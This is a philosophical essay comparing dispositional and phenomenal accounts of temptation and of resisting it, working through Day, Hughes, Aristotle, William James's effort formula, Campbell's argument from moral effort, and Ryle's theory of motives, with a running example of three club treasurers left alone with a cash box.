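# Dispositional and phenomenal accounts of temptation and of overcoming it

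## What temptation is, and two ways to explain it

Temptation is the condition of being drawn towards an act that one judges wrong, or that goes against something one has resolved. Religious writers have discussed it for much longer than modern philosophers have. Snider (2020), in *The Nature of Temptation*, found that moral philosophers had written very little about temptation itself, though a great deal about weakness of will, which is acting freely against one's own better judgement. Someone who resists temptation has done nothing wrong, and an onlooker may have seen nothing happen, but most people would still say that she struggled. Dispositional accounts explain this struggle as a conflict between tendencies to act, think and attend. Phenomenal accounts hold that it also consisted, at least in part, in felt desire and felt effort. The choice between these accounts affects which beings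 can be said to be tempted, including animals and AI systems.

Suppose three people each serve as treasurer of a sports club, and each spends an evening alone in the clubhouse with a cash box. Nobody has counted the money, so nobody would notice if fifty pounds went missing. Anna locks the box away and goes home, and it never crosses her mind to take anything. The money attracts Ben, but he thinks it would be wrong to take it, and he too locks the box away and goes home. Clara takes fifty pounds. Anna and Ben behave in much the same way, but only Ben has overcome a temptation, and a theory of temptation has to explain why.

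### From the tempter's offer to the state of being tempted

J. P. Day's 1993 account, one of the few modern analyses of temptation, begins with the person who tempts. *Temptation and the Manipulation of Desire* (Hughes 1999) sets out and criticises his definition, on which a tempter offers someone something the tempter believes will please them. A host offering sandwiches does this too, but Day's tempter also plays on a desire for something wrong when the other person's resistance is low, and must pass the offer off as innocent. Hughes gives the example of Frank, a recovering alcoholic who has gone five months without a drink, and whose colleague urges him at a retirement party to have just one for his friend's sake. Day also held that tempting and being tempted are always immoral, and that "tempt" is a success-verb, meaning that if Smith tempted Jones to do something, Jones did it.

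By this definition, nobody tempted any of the three treasurers, because no one offered them anything. Even if someone had made Ben an offer, he would not meet the definition, because he left the money where it was.

Hughes tested the claim about success against other verbs with the same grammar. If Smith provoked Jones to shoot Adams, then Jones shot Adams, but Smith can dare Jones to leap off a cliff even if Jones refuses. Hughes argues that tempting is like daring, because it isn't absurd to say that Smith tempted Jones to rob the bank but Jones took a nap instead. A successful tempter brings about the state of being tempted, and yielding is a further step. The tempter also doesn't always need to disguise the act. A thief who conspires with a bank employee can call the robbery a robbery and still find it, or make it, attractive.

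Hughes objects more broadly that Day described only one side of a relation. Temptation requires a wayward desire in the person tempted, but it does not require a tempter. Snider, following an objection by the philosopher A. T. Nuyen, gives the example of a passer-by who finds a dropped wallet and wants to keep it. The cash box is another such case.

Hughes therefore looked to the person tempted. He tentatively proposed a definition in 1999 and, as Snider reports, had adopted it by 2002. On this definition, a tempted person is in a state of mind that leaves him "disposed toward" something he takes to be bad or wrong. Hughes broke this into conditions. The person must have an effective desire, meaning one strong enough to move him to act. He must believe that the desire or its object is morally bad. He must also have some negative attitude that conflicts with the desire, so that he wavers.

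Hughes's definition depends on what a person believes is wrong. People can be mistaken about this, so they can be tempted to do right. Hughes gives the example of Oskar Schindler, who bribed German soldiers to save Jews from the death camps, but this is an odd example unless Schindler thought the bribes were wrong. Huckleberry Finn is a better example. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's retelling in *Weakness of Will* (2008), Huck judges that he ought to turn in his friend Jim, a slave, but fails to do it out of affection. On Hughes's definition, Huck does the right thing by giving in to temptation.

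Temptation requires more than desire. In loose speech, a person who says she is "tempted" to have another cup of coffee means only that she would like one. In the stricter sense, something in her must also oppose the desire. The philosopher Adam Pelser leaves out this conflict when he defines temptation as enticement to act contrary to virtue. Snider objects that, on this definition, a thoroughly wicked person would be tempted all day long, although nothing in him opposes what he wants. Bruxvoort (2021), in *Conflicted Rational Animals*, distinguishes temptation from wavering between two good options because it is normally easy to act on a temptation and difficult to act against it.

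A tempting desire need not conflict with a moral judgement. *How Temptation Works* (2024) gives the example of someone who plans to spend the morning writing, remembers that he can stream a World Cup match in his office, and drops the plan. He has wronged nobody, but he has given in to temptation. The paper also argues that people can give in without abandoning their decision, because a decision does not always settle exactly what keeping it requires. A definition of temptation therefore needs its second half, about what a person has resolved.

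Compulsion differs from temptation in the other direction. Mendlow (2014), in *What Temptation Could Not Be*, takes two truisms from ordinary thought and criminal law: resisting a powerful temptation is very hard, but it is not ordinarily impossible. The law on provocation fits both, since it reduces murder to manslaughter for a killer in the heat of passion but does not acquit him. Someone whom an urge leaves literally helpless has not yielded to temptation. The moral philosopher R. M. Hare thought that Medea's passions made her helpless in this way. But people often give in to temptation calmly, without losing control of themselves. J. L. Austin, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, imagines doing so at a college dinner, where he takes two segments of an ice cream that has been divided into one for each guest. Clara may have folded the notes into her purse just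 as calmly.

### Aristotle's four characters

Aristotle sorted people by differences of this kind in Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics* (Standard Ebooks edition). Cummings (2022) counts six states of character there. Aristotle sets aside two, the bestial and the superhuman, and discusses the other four at length. The virtuous person, called "temperate" in matters of pleasure, has no bad desires to overcome. The continent person has bad desires, knows that they are bad, and follows reason. The incontinent person also knows that the act is bad but does it out of passion. The vicious or "profligate" person does it because he believes that one should always pursue the pleasure at hand.

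So Anna is virtuous and Ben is continent. Aristotle saw that the two would be hard to tell apart by their actions. In a later chapter of *The Nicomachean Ethics*, he remarks that neither ever acts against reason for the sake of bodily pleasure, and that they differ in what they take delight in. Clara's classification depends on what she thinks of the theft. If she thinks it is fine for a treasurer to help herself, she is vicious, and she was not tempted, since nothing in her opposed the act. If she thinks it is wrong, she is incontinent and gave in to a temptation. We will assume that Clara thinks she ought to leave the money but takes it anyway.

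Aristotle's scheme does not fit these cases perfectly. He confined incontinence in the strict sense to bodily pleasures such as those of food, drink and sex, and would have called Clara "incontinent with respect to money", by analogy. His four characters are also settled states, and one evening is weak evidence of a settled state. Anna, for example, may have been too tired to think of stealing. Modern writers on weakness of will mostly use the term for a single act, which even a person of generally firm character can commit. Cummings goes further and argues that the continent and the incontinent are one kind of person, differing only in degree, in which case Ben might well give in next week and Clara resist.

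Aristotle's scheme has consequences for later debates about merit and about animals. He remarks that if the continent person's desires were weak, there would be nothing to admire in him. Long, in *Temptation and Easy Virtue*, finds ordinary opinion torn over whether virtue means struggling or not needing to. Aristotle also says that animals cannot be incontinent, because they have no universal judgements, only images and memories of particular things. His reason concerns what animals can judge rather than what they feel. On this view, a dog that steals a sausage has no general judgement about theft to act against.

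### Dispositions and experiences

For Aristotle, Ben differs from Anna in having a certain desire. The modern dispute is over what having it amounts to.

A disposition is a tendency to behave in certain ways in certain conditions. For example, a wine glass is fragile, which means roughly that it will break if it falls on a stone floor. It is fragile even if it stays in a cupboard and never breaks. Packing it in wool may keep it from breaking in a fall, but doesn't make the glass itself any less fragile.

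People have dispositions too, and theirs are far more varied. On a dispositional view, Ben is a little like the packed glass, except that his tendency to take the money is held in check by another tendency of his own, to leave alone what belongs to others. Both tendencies can leave traces. He looks at the box more often than he needs to, an excuse about borrowing occurs to him, and he is slow with the key. There are also facts about what he would have done if the box had been fuller or his rent overdue. Self-control is easy to describe in this way. An encyclopedia article, *Weakness of the Will*, explains it as mainly a robust capacity to do what one believes best when tempted to do otherwise, and a person can have that capacity while asleep.

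But a person can have a tendency to do something without being tempted to do it. Anna would perhaps steal if her children were starving, but that does not make her tempted this evening. Brian Leftow, another philosopher Snider discusses, holds that temptation requires a desire that is active at the time. So a dispositional theorist has to point to tendencies that the evening activated in Ben.

Presumably Ben's evening also felt like something. Phenomenal consciousness is experience in the sense that there is something it is like to have it. There is something it is like to have toothache or to smell burnt toast, and nothing, as far as anyone knows, that it is like to be a wine glass on its way to the floor. All sides can agree that Ben felt a pull towards the box and some strain in turning away. They disagree about whether the pull and the strain were part of his temptation and his resistance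 or only went along with them. Three positions are open:

- The dispositional account: being tempted and resisting consist wholly in dispositions to act, think and attend, and in the exercise of those dispositions. Gilbert Ryle's theory of motives, from 1949, is its classic source.
- The phenomenal account: felt experience is a necessary part of being tempted, of resisting, or of both.
- The mixed account: the relevant dispositions include dispositions to have certain experiences, such as a tendency to feel a pull when the box is in view.

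The phenomenal account leaves room for dispositions. Its defender claims only that the feeling is necessary for temptation, so she can agree that a pang that gave Ben no inclination to reach for the money would hardly be a temptation. She can also limit her claim to being tempted, since perhaps no one is tempted without felt desire even though resisting can be effortless.

Two imaginary cases help to distinguish the mixed account from the dispositional account and from the form of the phenomenal account that makes felt desire necessary for temptation. In the first, a double of Ben glances, hesitates, makes excuses to himself and goes home without the money, but has no conscious experience. On the dispositional account, the double resisted a temptation. On the mixed account he did not, because a being that cannot feel has no tendency to feel. He was not tempted on the phenomenal account either,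 because he felt no desire. In the second case, Ben himself is deep in a telephone call, and his eyes keep going back to the box although he feels no pull. The mixed account, like the dispositional one, can count him as tempted, because he still has the tendency to feel a pull. If temptation requires felt desire, he is not tempted.

Published definitions disagree about cases close to the telephone case. Nuyen requires the tempted person to be conscious that the desire conflicts with a resolve or some other attitude. Leftow allows unconscious temptation: a man may hide from himself how much he wants admiration, and so fail to see that this desire draws him to some foolish stunt. Leftow's example counts against the phenomenal account only if the man doesn't feel the desire, and he could feel it but misread it. Nuyen's condition requires awareness of a fact, which is different from a feeling.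 Hughes can be read either way, because he defines temptation by what a person is "disposed toward" but also faults Day for neglecting the experience of being tempted.

### What the struggle was, why it ended as it did, and how anyone could tell

Some of the disagreement comes from confusing three questions about Ben: what his struggle consisted in, what explains its outcome, and what evidence there is that it took place. A doctor can easily separate such questions in a case of measles. Measles is a viral infection, the child recovered because of her immune system, and the doctor recognized the disease by the rash.

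A theorist can give one kind of explanation for the struggle and another for its outcome. One might hold that Ben's struggle consisted in a felt pull and a felt effort against it, but that he got home because of a habit of locking up at ten o'clock, which he did not feel at all. Another might explain the struggle dispositionally, as a conflict between opposed tendencies, and its outcome experientially, as the result of a sudden stab of shame. Both could cite the same evidence, such as Ben's long pause at the cupboard or what he told a friend the next day.

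How someone learns of a temptation does not settle what the temptation is. Other people can learn of Ben's temptation only through his words and conduct, but it does not follow that the temptation was nothing more than tendencies to speak and behave. Nor did it have to consist in a feeling just because Ben may know of it from the way it felt. People often learn that they are tired from a headache, even though being tired is different from having a headache.

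Most people would treat Clara's theft as some evidence about what she believes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hare made the stronger claim that if she was able to leave the money but took it, she did not genuinely judge that she ought to leave it. Hare thus treats conduct as settling what a person's principles are, rather than just as evidence of them. On this view, Clara as described could not exist. That is a serious problem for the view, since people seem to do what they think they should not on most days.

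An account of what temptation is also affects what we can say about resisting it. Mendlow argues that the two leading theories of temptation both get resistance wrong. One theory holds that being tempted is a matter of something's looking good, but then resisting should take no effort, because a person can simply not go along with how a thing looks. The other holds that being tempted consists in felt motivation, which should make resisting impossible. Mendlow proposes instead that one important variety of temptation is a basic attraction, which evaluation and motivation usually accompany but which reduces to neither. Whether or not that is right, his argument means that anyone who identifies temptation with a felt pull, and also holds that this pull is what moves people to act, has to explain how Ben could feel it and still go home without the money.

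## Felt effort as the mark of moral struggle, 1890–1957

Most people would say that Ben resisted the pull of the money by making an effort. The American psychologist and philosopher William James gave this kind of explanation in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), where his chapter on the will describes in detail what resisting a temptation feels like. In the 1950s the Glasgow philosopher C. A. Campbell argued from much the same experience that people have free will. Both men relied on introspection, and much of the dispute about their work concerns how much introspection can establish.

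### Deciding with effort

James sorted decisions into five types by how they feel to the person deciding. Often the reasons gradually settle in favor of one side, and the person follows it without strain. Sometimes he gets tired of hesitating and lets an accident decide for him, or finds himself already acting and throws himself into it. Grief or fear may also turn him suddenly serious, so that the projects he had been toying with lose their attraction. Only in the fifth type does he feel what James called "the slow dead heave of the will". He keeps both options in mind and knows what he is giving up as he decides, whereas in most other decisions he more or less stops thinking about the losing option.

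James thought that the great majority of decisions involve no effort. He suggested that people overestimate how often they make an effort because, while they deliberate, they feel how hard it would be to decide at that moment. When the decision later comes easily, they wrongly remember making the effort. This is an awkward admission for James, since it means that people can be wrong about their own efforts, at least in memory. Ben could make this mistake when he tells a friend about his evening.

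According to James, acting takes effort when a rarer and more ideal motive has to overcome an instinctive or habitual one. Appetites, passions, habits and things close at hand normally move people most strongly, and abstract or distant considerations least. The notes in the cash box are a yard away from Ben, while the trust of the club's members is an abstraction.

### James's formula

James put this into symbols. P stands for the propensity, which in Ben's case is his inclination to take the money, I for the ideal impulse, and E for the effort:

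I (by itself) < P

I + E > P

Suppose that Ben's impulse to be honest has a strength of 3 and his inclination to take the money a strength of 5, in invented units. Without effort, he takes the money. To resist, he needs to add an effort of more than 2 to the honest impulse. An effort of 2.5, for example, raises it to 5.5, and he goes home without the money. If the box were fuller and the inclination had a strength of 9, he would need an effort of more than 6. James accordingly held that the strength of the resistance determines how much effort it takes to overcome it.

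James also defined moral action as "action in the line of the greatest resistance", a definition that the formula puts into symbols. Physical bodies take the line of least resistance, but people do not describe their hard choices that way. A patient who stifles his cries under the surgeon's knife feels that he is taking the harder line and speaks of conquering his impulses, whereas a drunkard, James observed, never claims to have conquered his sobriety. James concluded that ideals seem to need reinforcement to prevail, while propensities do not.

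The contrast is less clear than James made it. A nervous first-time thief may have to work himself up to the theft, and could naturally say that he overcame his scruples. The definition also has an odd result for Anna, whom Aristotle would call virtuous. She met no resistance, so by this standard there was nothing moral about her leaving the money alone. James said only that the definition fits the appearances. But he also wrote, at the end of his discussion of free will, that the effort a person can make is the direct measure of his worth, and on that view Anna deserves very little credit for her evening.

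### Effort as attention

The formula does not specify what the effort consists in, and James's answer was attention. He argued that walking away from a fight is physically no harder than starting one, so the difficulty must be mental. A person in the grip of a passion thinks only of what suits it, and other thoughts vanish almost as soon as they appear. Effort keeps the unwelcome thought in mind. If the thought stays long enough, it calls up related thoughts, the person's state of mind changes, and the action follows without any further act of will.

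James illustrated this with a drunkard's excuses. The drink is a new brand and he ought to try it, or someone has already poured it and it would be a sin to waste it, or it is Christmas Day. He will accept any description of what he is doing except that he is being a drunkard. James thought that if the man can keep that description in mind on every new occasion, he is unlikely to remain a drunkard for long. Ben's idea that he would only be borrowing the fifty pounds is the same kind of excuse. On James's account, Ben's struggle is largely to keep calling the act stealing.

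James added, as a qualification, that attention cannot be the whole of the will, because people sometimes consent to a course while opposing thoughts are still in their minds, as they do in every decision of the fifth type. He admitted that he could point to this experience of consent but not analyse it.

A defender of the dispositional account could accept much of this. She could say that Ben has a tendency to keep the word "stealing" in mind when excuses occur to him, and that he exercised it that evening. She would deny only that the strain was essential to exercising it. One of James's own cases supports her. He reported that many common drunkards have no thirst for drink and may find the taste repugnant, yet find themselves preparing to drink when they see a bottle. He described them as falling prey to temptation, although he thought they might feel very little. If he was right, a person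 can give in to temptation with hardly any felt desire. Someone who thinks that temptation requires felt desire would have to say that these drinkers were acting from habit and were not tempted.

### Measuring effort apart from the outcome

In the worked example, Ben's effort had to exceed 2. If the only evidence that it did is that he left the money, the formula explains nothing, because it would have fitted just as well if he had taken the money. His effort would then have been too small. The outcome does not determine the other two numbers either. Ben's leaving the money is consistent with I = 3, P = 5 and E = 2.5, with I = 3, P = 4 and E = 1.5, and with I = 6, P = 5 and no effort.

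James noticed both difficulties but did not raise them against his own formula. He remarked that if we define the line of least resistance as whichever line a person follows, then of course everyone follows it. In discussing people who cannot control themselves, he pointed out that conduct depends on the ratio between impulse and restraint, so an observer cannot tell from conduct alone which of the two has changed. He quoted a physician, Dr. Clouston, who compared such cases to a runaway carriage, where the driver may be too weak to control good horses or the horses may be too wild for any driver.

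One of James's own examples makes the problem vivid. In 1775 the Italian poet Alfieri was trying to break with a woman who lived across the street, and he sat at home for hours with cords, hidden under a cloak, binding him to a chair. He did not go to her, but that tells us about the cords and not about how much effort he was making in the chair. (It took some resolution to ask for the cords, of course.)

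The formula would have content only if E were measured in another way. The obvious way is to ask people how hard they are trying, as psychologists have since done in experiments. But this assumes that the feeling of effort rises and falls with the effort that overcomes temptation, which is disputed.

James thought that psychology could not settle whether the will is free. In his view, nobody can doubt that the feeling of effort exists, but what it signifies is open to question. He reduced the problem of free will to whether the object before a person's mind fixes exactly how much effort he will make, or whether he could have made more or less with the same object before him. It seems to us that we could have. But to check this, a psychologist would have to measure everything that preceded the effort and show that only one amount could follow, and James believed that such measurements would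 always be beyond human reach. He believed in free will himself, but on ethical grounds, which he left out of the book.

James also took seriously a rival explanation of the feeling. The German psychologist Theodor Lipps held that we feel effort when one force uses itself up in cancelling another, so there is no separate E to add. In Ben's case, the honest side would have had a strength of 5.5 all along, most of which was used up cancelling the 5 on the other side. Both sides would be Ben's, and he would call one "my effort" and the other "the temptation" only because he identified with the larger. James admired the simplicity of this view and saw no need for science to give it up. But if strain comes from conflict, Clara might have felt as much of it as Ben did, right up to the moment she took the money, which counts against using felt effort as the mark of resistance.

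### Campbell's argument from moral effort

James had left the freedom of effort outside psychology. Campbell thought that the experience of effort was the best evidence anyone could have for it. He set out his case in two lectures published together in 1957. *Self-Activity and Its Modes* (Campbell 1957) describes the experience, and Campbell (1957), in *Has the Self “Free Will”?*, defends the belief in freedom that goes with it. Applied to Ben, the argument runs as follows:

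1. Ben thinks that he ought to leave the money, but his strongest desire is to take it.
2. His strongest desire results from his character, as it has developed so far, in this situation.
3. He has to decide whether to make the effort to resist that desire, and he experiences the decision as his own.
4. His character cannot decide whether to oppose itself. So he experiences the decision as coming from him but not from his formed character.
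5. While he is deciding, he cannot help believing that he could decide either way.
6. The usual objections to trusting this belief fail. It is therefore reasonable to think that Ben is free in the way that moral responsibility requires.

Campbell anticipated the worry that the first step is circular. Some philosophers held that we can identify a person's strongest desire only by seeing what he does, in which case nobody could act against it. Campbell replied that Ben can identify his strongest desire before he acts, by asking himself what he would do if his desires alone determined his choice. This gives Ben some idea of P before the outcome, though it rests only on his own judgement.

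The first five steps concern how the situation appears to Ben, and only the sixth concerns whether he is free. Campbell insisted on this division. He allowed that the conviction of freedom might be a delusion, and in the last part of the second lecture he tried to answer the main arguments against trusting it. He also limited freedom to a small share of choices. In perhaps 99 per cent of them, he thought, duty and desire do not conflict, and people do what they most want. This let him explain why we can so often predict what our friends will do. Even in a moral struggle we can make rough predictions, because the greater the effort someone needs to make, the less likely he is to make it. For example, a chronic drinker will probably give in to a temptation that a moderate drinker would resist.

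This last concession is hard to reconcile with Campbell's claim that heredity and environment do not affect moral effort. Heredity and upbringing help to make a drinker's craving strong, and Campbell agreed that a strong craving makes the effort less likely. He could answer that the craving does not determine whether the drinker makes the effort, but then Ben's effort still depends partly on his luck.

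The fourth step is the weakest. It presents an inference as an experience, and the inference works only if everything in Ben's character favours giving in to temptation. But his honesty is as much a part of his character as his liking for money, and one settled trait can surely oppose another. *The Search for the Self* (1976) makes a similar objection to the idea that strength of will has nothing to do with the character that experience forms. Both a person's victories over temptation and his defeats express his character. Campbell would reply that Ben feels himself going against his strongest inclination. That may be true, but it doesn't show that nothing in his character explains why he does so.

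### Nowell-Smith and Franklin

P. H. Nowell-Smith criticised an earlier version of Campbell's view in his book *Ethics*, and Campbell answered him in an appendix, *A Reply to Mr. Nowell-Smith* (1957). Nowell-Smith granted that he might know by introspection what it is like to choose, but denied that anyone could know in this way that a choice had no determining cause. Campbell agreed, saying that introspection reveals only a belief that one is acting freely, which seems impossible to get rid of. He still counted this as important evidence, since he thought that only the person making a decision can observe it directly, but he accepted that metaphysics, science and ethics also bear on whether the belief is true.

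Nowell-Smith also argued that feelings of effort are occurrences, like aches and twinges. If Ben answers the question "Did I try?" by checking whether he had such a feeling, then his effort was something that happened to him, and it would be strange to praise him for it. Campbell agreed that passive feelings, such as tension in the head, accompany effort, but replied that Ben is asking whether he exerted himself, which he knows from having done it. Gilbert Ryle had by this time rejected the idea of inner acts of will, and a follower of Ryle would ask what exertion Ben could be aware of beyond the tension and the things he did.

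Nowell-Smith raised a further objection about people who fail. Suppose Clara could have tried harder but did not. He saw only three possibilities: her failure to try harder had no explanation, it was due to circumstances beyond her control, or she did not try hard enough to try. He thought she would be blameless in the first two cases. The third leads to an infinite regress, because we can ask the same question about her trying to try. Campbell accepted that her failure had no explanation but denied that this excused her. He held that a free decision is a creative act, which nothing determines except the agent's making it, and that to demand a further cause is to assume that determinism is true.

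Campbell is right that his opponent can't simply assume determinism, but his answer doesn't explain why a person makes the effort on one occasion and not on another. Suppose Ben has the same character, desires and thoughts on two evenings, but makes the effort on only one. Nothing about him beforehand accounts for the difference. Campbell can say that Ben made the difference himself, and that anyone who has resisted a temptation knows what this means. But telling people to consult their own experience won't do much to explain the idea to those who find it empty.

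R. L. Franklin, writing in the early 1960s, complained that Campbell had not justified his sharp division between moral choices and all others. Campbell had defended the division in 1957 by arguing that only the thought of duty could give someone a motive for choosing against his strongest desire. He had also considered a man who picks the thing he wants less because he is annoyed at being told that he must follow his strongest desire. According to Campbell, this man's strongest desire is now to prove that he is free, so he is still following it.

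But a determinist can treat Ben in the same way. Perhaps the thought of the club's trust gave Ben a new strongest desire, to be someone who deserves it. People also seem to feel the same effort when they keep resolutions that have nothing to do with duty. Someone who stays at his desk during a World Cup match may struggle against the wish to watch it, and feel sure that he could do either. Campbell has to say that this man did what he most wanted, and that he is confused if he thinks he could have chosen regardless of his desires. If introspection can mislead this man, it is difficult to see why Campbell trusts it in Ben's case.

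### Whether the effort caused the result

Even if Ben made an effort and felt it, the effort may not be why he left the money. He might have strained against the temptation for ten minutes and then locked the box out of embarrassment because the caretaker walked in.

A case in Campbell's *Self-Activity and Its Modes* illustrates the same distinction. A man whose arm is suddenly paralysed tries to move it and feels active in trying, but the arm does not move. Campbell argues that the man really was active, and was wrong only to expect the movement. This is a good defence of the reality of trying, but it separates trying from succeeding. Campbell thought that an act of will has an intrinsic tendency to bring about what it aims at, if other conditions are favourable. Even so, Ben could not tell from the feeling alone whether his effort was decisive or whether those other conditions would have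 been enough without it.

It is also unclear what people feel when they feel effort. John Dewey's article *The Psychology of Effort* (1897) distinguishes several views. On one, the feeling is an awareness of purely mental activity, separate from any muscular sensation. On another, all felt effort consists of bodily sensations, even when someone is resisting temptation. If this second view is correct, Ben's strain might be a tight jaw and a held breath, and these might be effects of his conflict that did nothing to resolve it. James mentioned a similar view, on which the feeling of moral activity is only tension in the brow, the throat and the breathing, but could not bring himself to accept it. Yet he had been much stricter about bodily movement, holding that we feel only the sensations that come back from a moving arm and not the outgoing nerve current that moves it.

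Repeated observation would help more than closer introspection. If Ben faced the same box in the same mood on fifty evenings, and left the money when he felt himself trying and took it when he did not, that would be good evidence that the feeling and the restraint were connected. It would not show that the feeling caused the restraint, since one process in his brain might produce both. But the phenomenal account does not require the feeling to be the cause. Its defender can say that felt effort was part of Ben's resisting, and leave open what caused him to leave the money. She would then have to give up James's formula as an explanation of why Ben succeeded, because in the formula the effort decides the outcome.

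## Ryle's explanation of temptation by dispositions, 1949

James and Campbell both took Ben's effort to be an inner act that he was aware of and that helped determine what he did. In *The Concept of Mind*, the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1949) denied that such acts lie behind what people do. He wanted to discredit the picture of the mind as a private theatre attached to the body, which he called "the ghost in the machine". His book has no chapter on temptation, but its chapters on the will and on emotion contain most of what a dispositional account of temptation needs.

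### Objections to acts of will

Ryle argued against the theory of volitions, mental acts that are supposed to turn thoughts or wishes into bodily movements. On this theory, a man who deliberately pulls a trigger first performs an inner act of willing, which makes the muscles of his finger contract, and he deserves praise or blame only because of that inner act. Ryle made four objections.

Ryle's first objection to volitions is that nobody reports them. People don't say that they performed five easy volitions and two hard ones before lunch. Ryle imagines a boy on a high diving board and asks whether he willed to dive when he set foot on the ladder, when he counted to three without diving, or just before he sprang. The boy would have no idea. Nor could a believer in volitions say how many he needs to recite "Little Miss Muffet" backwards, although his theory implies that he is conscious of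 every one.

Second, nobody could know about anyone else's volitions. A judge sees only what the accused did, and would have to guess that an act of will preceded it. A confession would not help, because confessing is just another thing the accused does with his body. Even the man who pulled the trigger could not know that his willing caused the shot, since for all he knows something else did.

Thirdly, the link between volition and movement is a mystery that, unlike the cause of cancer, research could not solve. The theory places volitions outside the physical world and muscles inside it, which leaves no place for the connection between them.

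Ryle's last objection is that volitions lead to a regress. Theorists introduced them to explain what makes an action voluntary. But people also think, imagine and concentrate voluntarily, so some mental acts must come from volitions too. If a volition is not itself voluntary, it is absurd to call the action it causes voluntary. If it is voluntary, it needs an earlier volition, and so on without end. A theorist could say that volitions are neither voluntary nor involuntary, but then "virtuous" and "wicked" presumably don't apply to them either, and moralists had wanted volitions so that they could apply those words.

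These objections are weaker against James's felt effort than against volitions in general. James thought that most decisions involve no effort, and people do report the ones that do, saying that they had to force themselves and that it was exhausting. Ryle knew this, and pointed out that a person can grit his teeth, clench his fists, brace himself to go to the dentist and still not go. His example gives good reason to deny that bracing oneself is what makes an action voluntary, but not to deny that it is sometimes part of resisting a temptation. The objection about causes applies better to felt effort, and Campbell's account of effort had already faced it.

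### Inclinations and their strength

Ryle replaced inner pushes with inclinations, which he also called motives. An inclination is a tendency to do certain sorts of things on purpose. A vain man, for example, talks about himself, seeks out important people, avoids hearing others praised and daydreams about his own successes. Ryle argued that the man does not feel a special pang of vanity each time, because if he did, he would be the first to notice how vain he was, and he is usually the last.

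Another of his examples is a student interested in symbolic logic. The student reads about it, works out problems and skips lectures on other subjects. If his interest consisted in feelings that came over him every twenty minutes, we would have to ask what motivated him to work in between. And the keener he was, the more these feelings would distract him from the logic.

Ryle held that a motive explains an action in the way that brittleness explains why a glass broke. We can say that the glass broke because a stone hit it, which is an event, or because it was brittle, which means that it is the kind of thing that flies to pieces when something hits it. Similarly, for Ryle, "he boasted from vanity" means that he boasted on meeting a stranger, and that he does this whenever he sees a chance of winning admiration.

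Ben's liking for money would then be a set of tendencies. Perhaps he haggles, checks his change, and plans what he would do with a windfall. His honesty is another set of tendencies, such as telling a shopkeeper who has undercharged him and repaying small debts before anyone asks. Ben doesn't need to be feeling anything in particular to have either set.

Inclinations also differ in strength. Ryle describes a man who is very avaricious and rather fond of gardening. He does and thinks more about getting rich than about his flower beds, and when he has to choose between buying orchids and keeping his money, he probably keeps the money. According to Ryle, describing the strength of someone's motives just means describing how he tends to distribute his activities, including private ones such as daydreaming. Part of the evidence is which motive he acts on when he can't satisfy both.

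James had to add effort to his formula because he thought of a motive's strength as how hard it pushes at the time of decision, so the weaker motive could not win without help. For Ryle, a motive's strength is a disposition that a person has over a period of their life. The gardener might therefore act on the weaker motive for once and keep the orchids, just as a better tennis player sometimes loses, and we need not suppose that anything reinforced that motive.

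But this way of measuring strength is awkward to apply to people who always resist. Suppose Ben has been alone with the cash box on fifty evenings and never taken a penny. If we count only the outcomes, his inclination to take the money is as weak as Anna's. Ryle can reply that outcomes are only part of the evidence, and that Ben has spent many of those evenings thinking about the money. That seems right, but then in a case like Ben's, nearly all the evidence for a strong temptation has to come from what he thinks, imagines and notices.

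### Agitation and the feelings that go with it

Ryle used the term "agitation" for what results when one inclination conflicts with another or when the facts block an inclination. In the first case, someone might want to live in the country and also want a job that would keep him in town. In the second, someone who wants to live might be dying. Ryle compared agitations to eddies, which need two currents, or a current and a rock. Just as the currents are not themselves eddies, the inclinations that an agitation requires are not themselves disturbances.

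Ryle's example of a heavy smoker fits temptation well. A smoker who has run out of matches and a smoker in Lent are both in this condition, but only the second has the conflict that temptation requires, because something of his own opposes the smoking. Ben is like the smoker in Lent. He has the box, the key and an empty clubhouse, so the only obstacle is his own inclination to leave other people's money alone.

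Someone who is agitated dithers, fidgets or can't think what to do. These are symptoms, not things he does for a purpose. Ryle's example was a woman who wrings her hands in anguish. No single symptom has to be present, just as a person can have indigestion for an hour without being in pain if he has enough of the other usual signs. So Ben could be agitated while he is absorbed in a telephone call and feels no pull, provided his eyes keep going back to the box.

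Ryle's explanation of felt desire therefore reverses James's. He thought that feelings such as pangs, qualms and hankerings are signs of agitation, much as stomach-aches are signs of indigestion. People have these feelings because something is stopping them from acting, and the feelings are not the cause of what they do on purpose. If Ben felt a pull towards the money, he felt it because he wanted the money and was not taking it. The feeling doesn't reveal its own cause, so Ben has to diagnose it, and he might mistake a twinge of fear for a twinge of conscience.

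Ryle's explanation fits many temptations. Someone who wants a biscuit and eats it may feel no hankering, while someone on a diet thinks about biscuits most of the time. It also explains why a student interested in logic feels no interest while working but is vexed when interrupted. But people sometimes feel a craving before anything has stopped them from satisfying it, and the craving seems to be why they go to the cupboard. Ryle would have to say that even then they want something they do not yet have.

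Anna fits easily into this scheme. Ryle says that a miser or a saint may have one motive so strong that nothing else can seriously compete with it, and would, in a kind world, never be at odds with himself. Anna need not be a saint, but where the club's money is concerned, she has no second motive to conflict with the first.

### Strength of will

Ben dithered, but he locked the box and went home. Ryle explained such success by strength of will, which he defined as a propensity to stick to tasks without being deterred or diverted. A resolute person does not let his attention wander, does not grumble, and does not think much about how tired or frightened he is. A weak-willed person is easily put off, and tends to decide that another day would be better or that the reasons for the task were never very strong. The resolute person can resist temptations to drop a task without first making a resolution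 or telling himself that he will finish it.

An effort of will is then an exercise of this tenacity when the obstacles are unusually great or the temptations to do something else are unusually strong. It may come with some ritual of bracing oneself, but it need not. Ryle thought such rituals show fear of giving in more than resoluteness. On this account, Ben made an effort of will if he carried on locking up while strongly inclined to take the money, even if he did not strain or lecture himself.

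Clara had less of this tenacity, at least that evening. Ryle can also explain in what sense she could have done better. To decide whether a boy is at fault for tying a granny knot instead of a reef knot, he says, we ask whether the boy had learned the right knot and usually tied it correctly, and whether panic, fever, numb fingers or another person stopped him. We do not ask whether he performed an inner act. Clara too had often left other people's money alone, and nothing prevented her from doing so that evening. The comparison is imperfect, because the boy was careless and Clara took the money on purpose. But it avoids the question Nowell-Smith put to Campbell, whether she tried hard enough to try.

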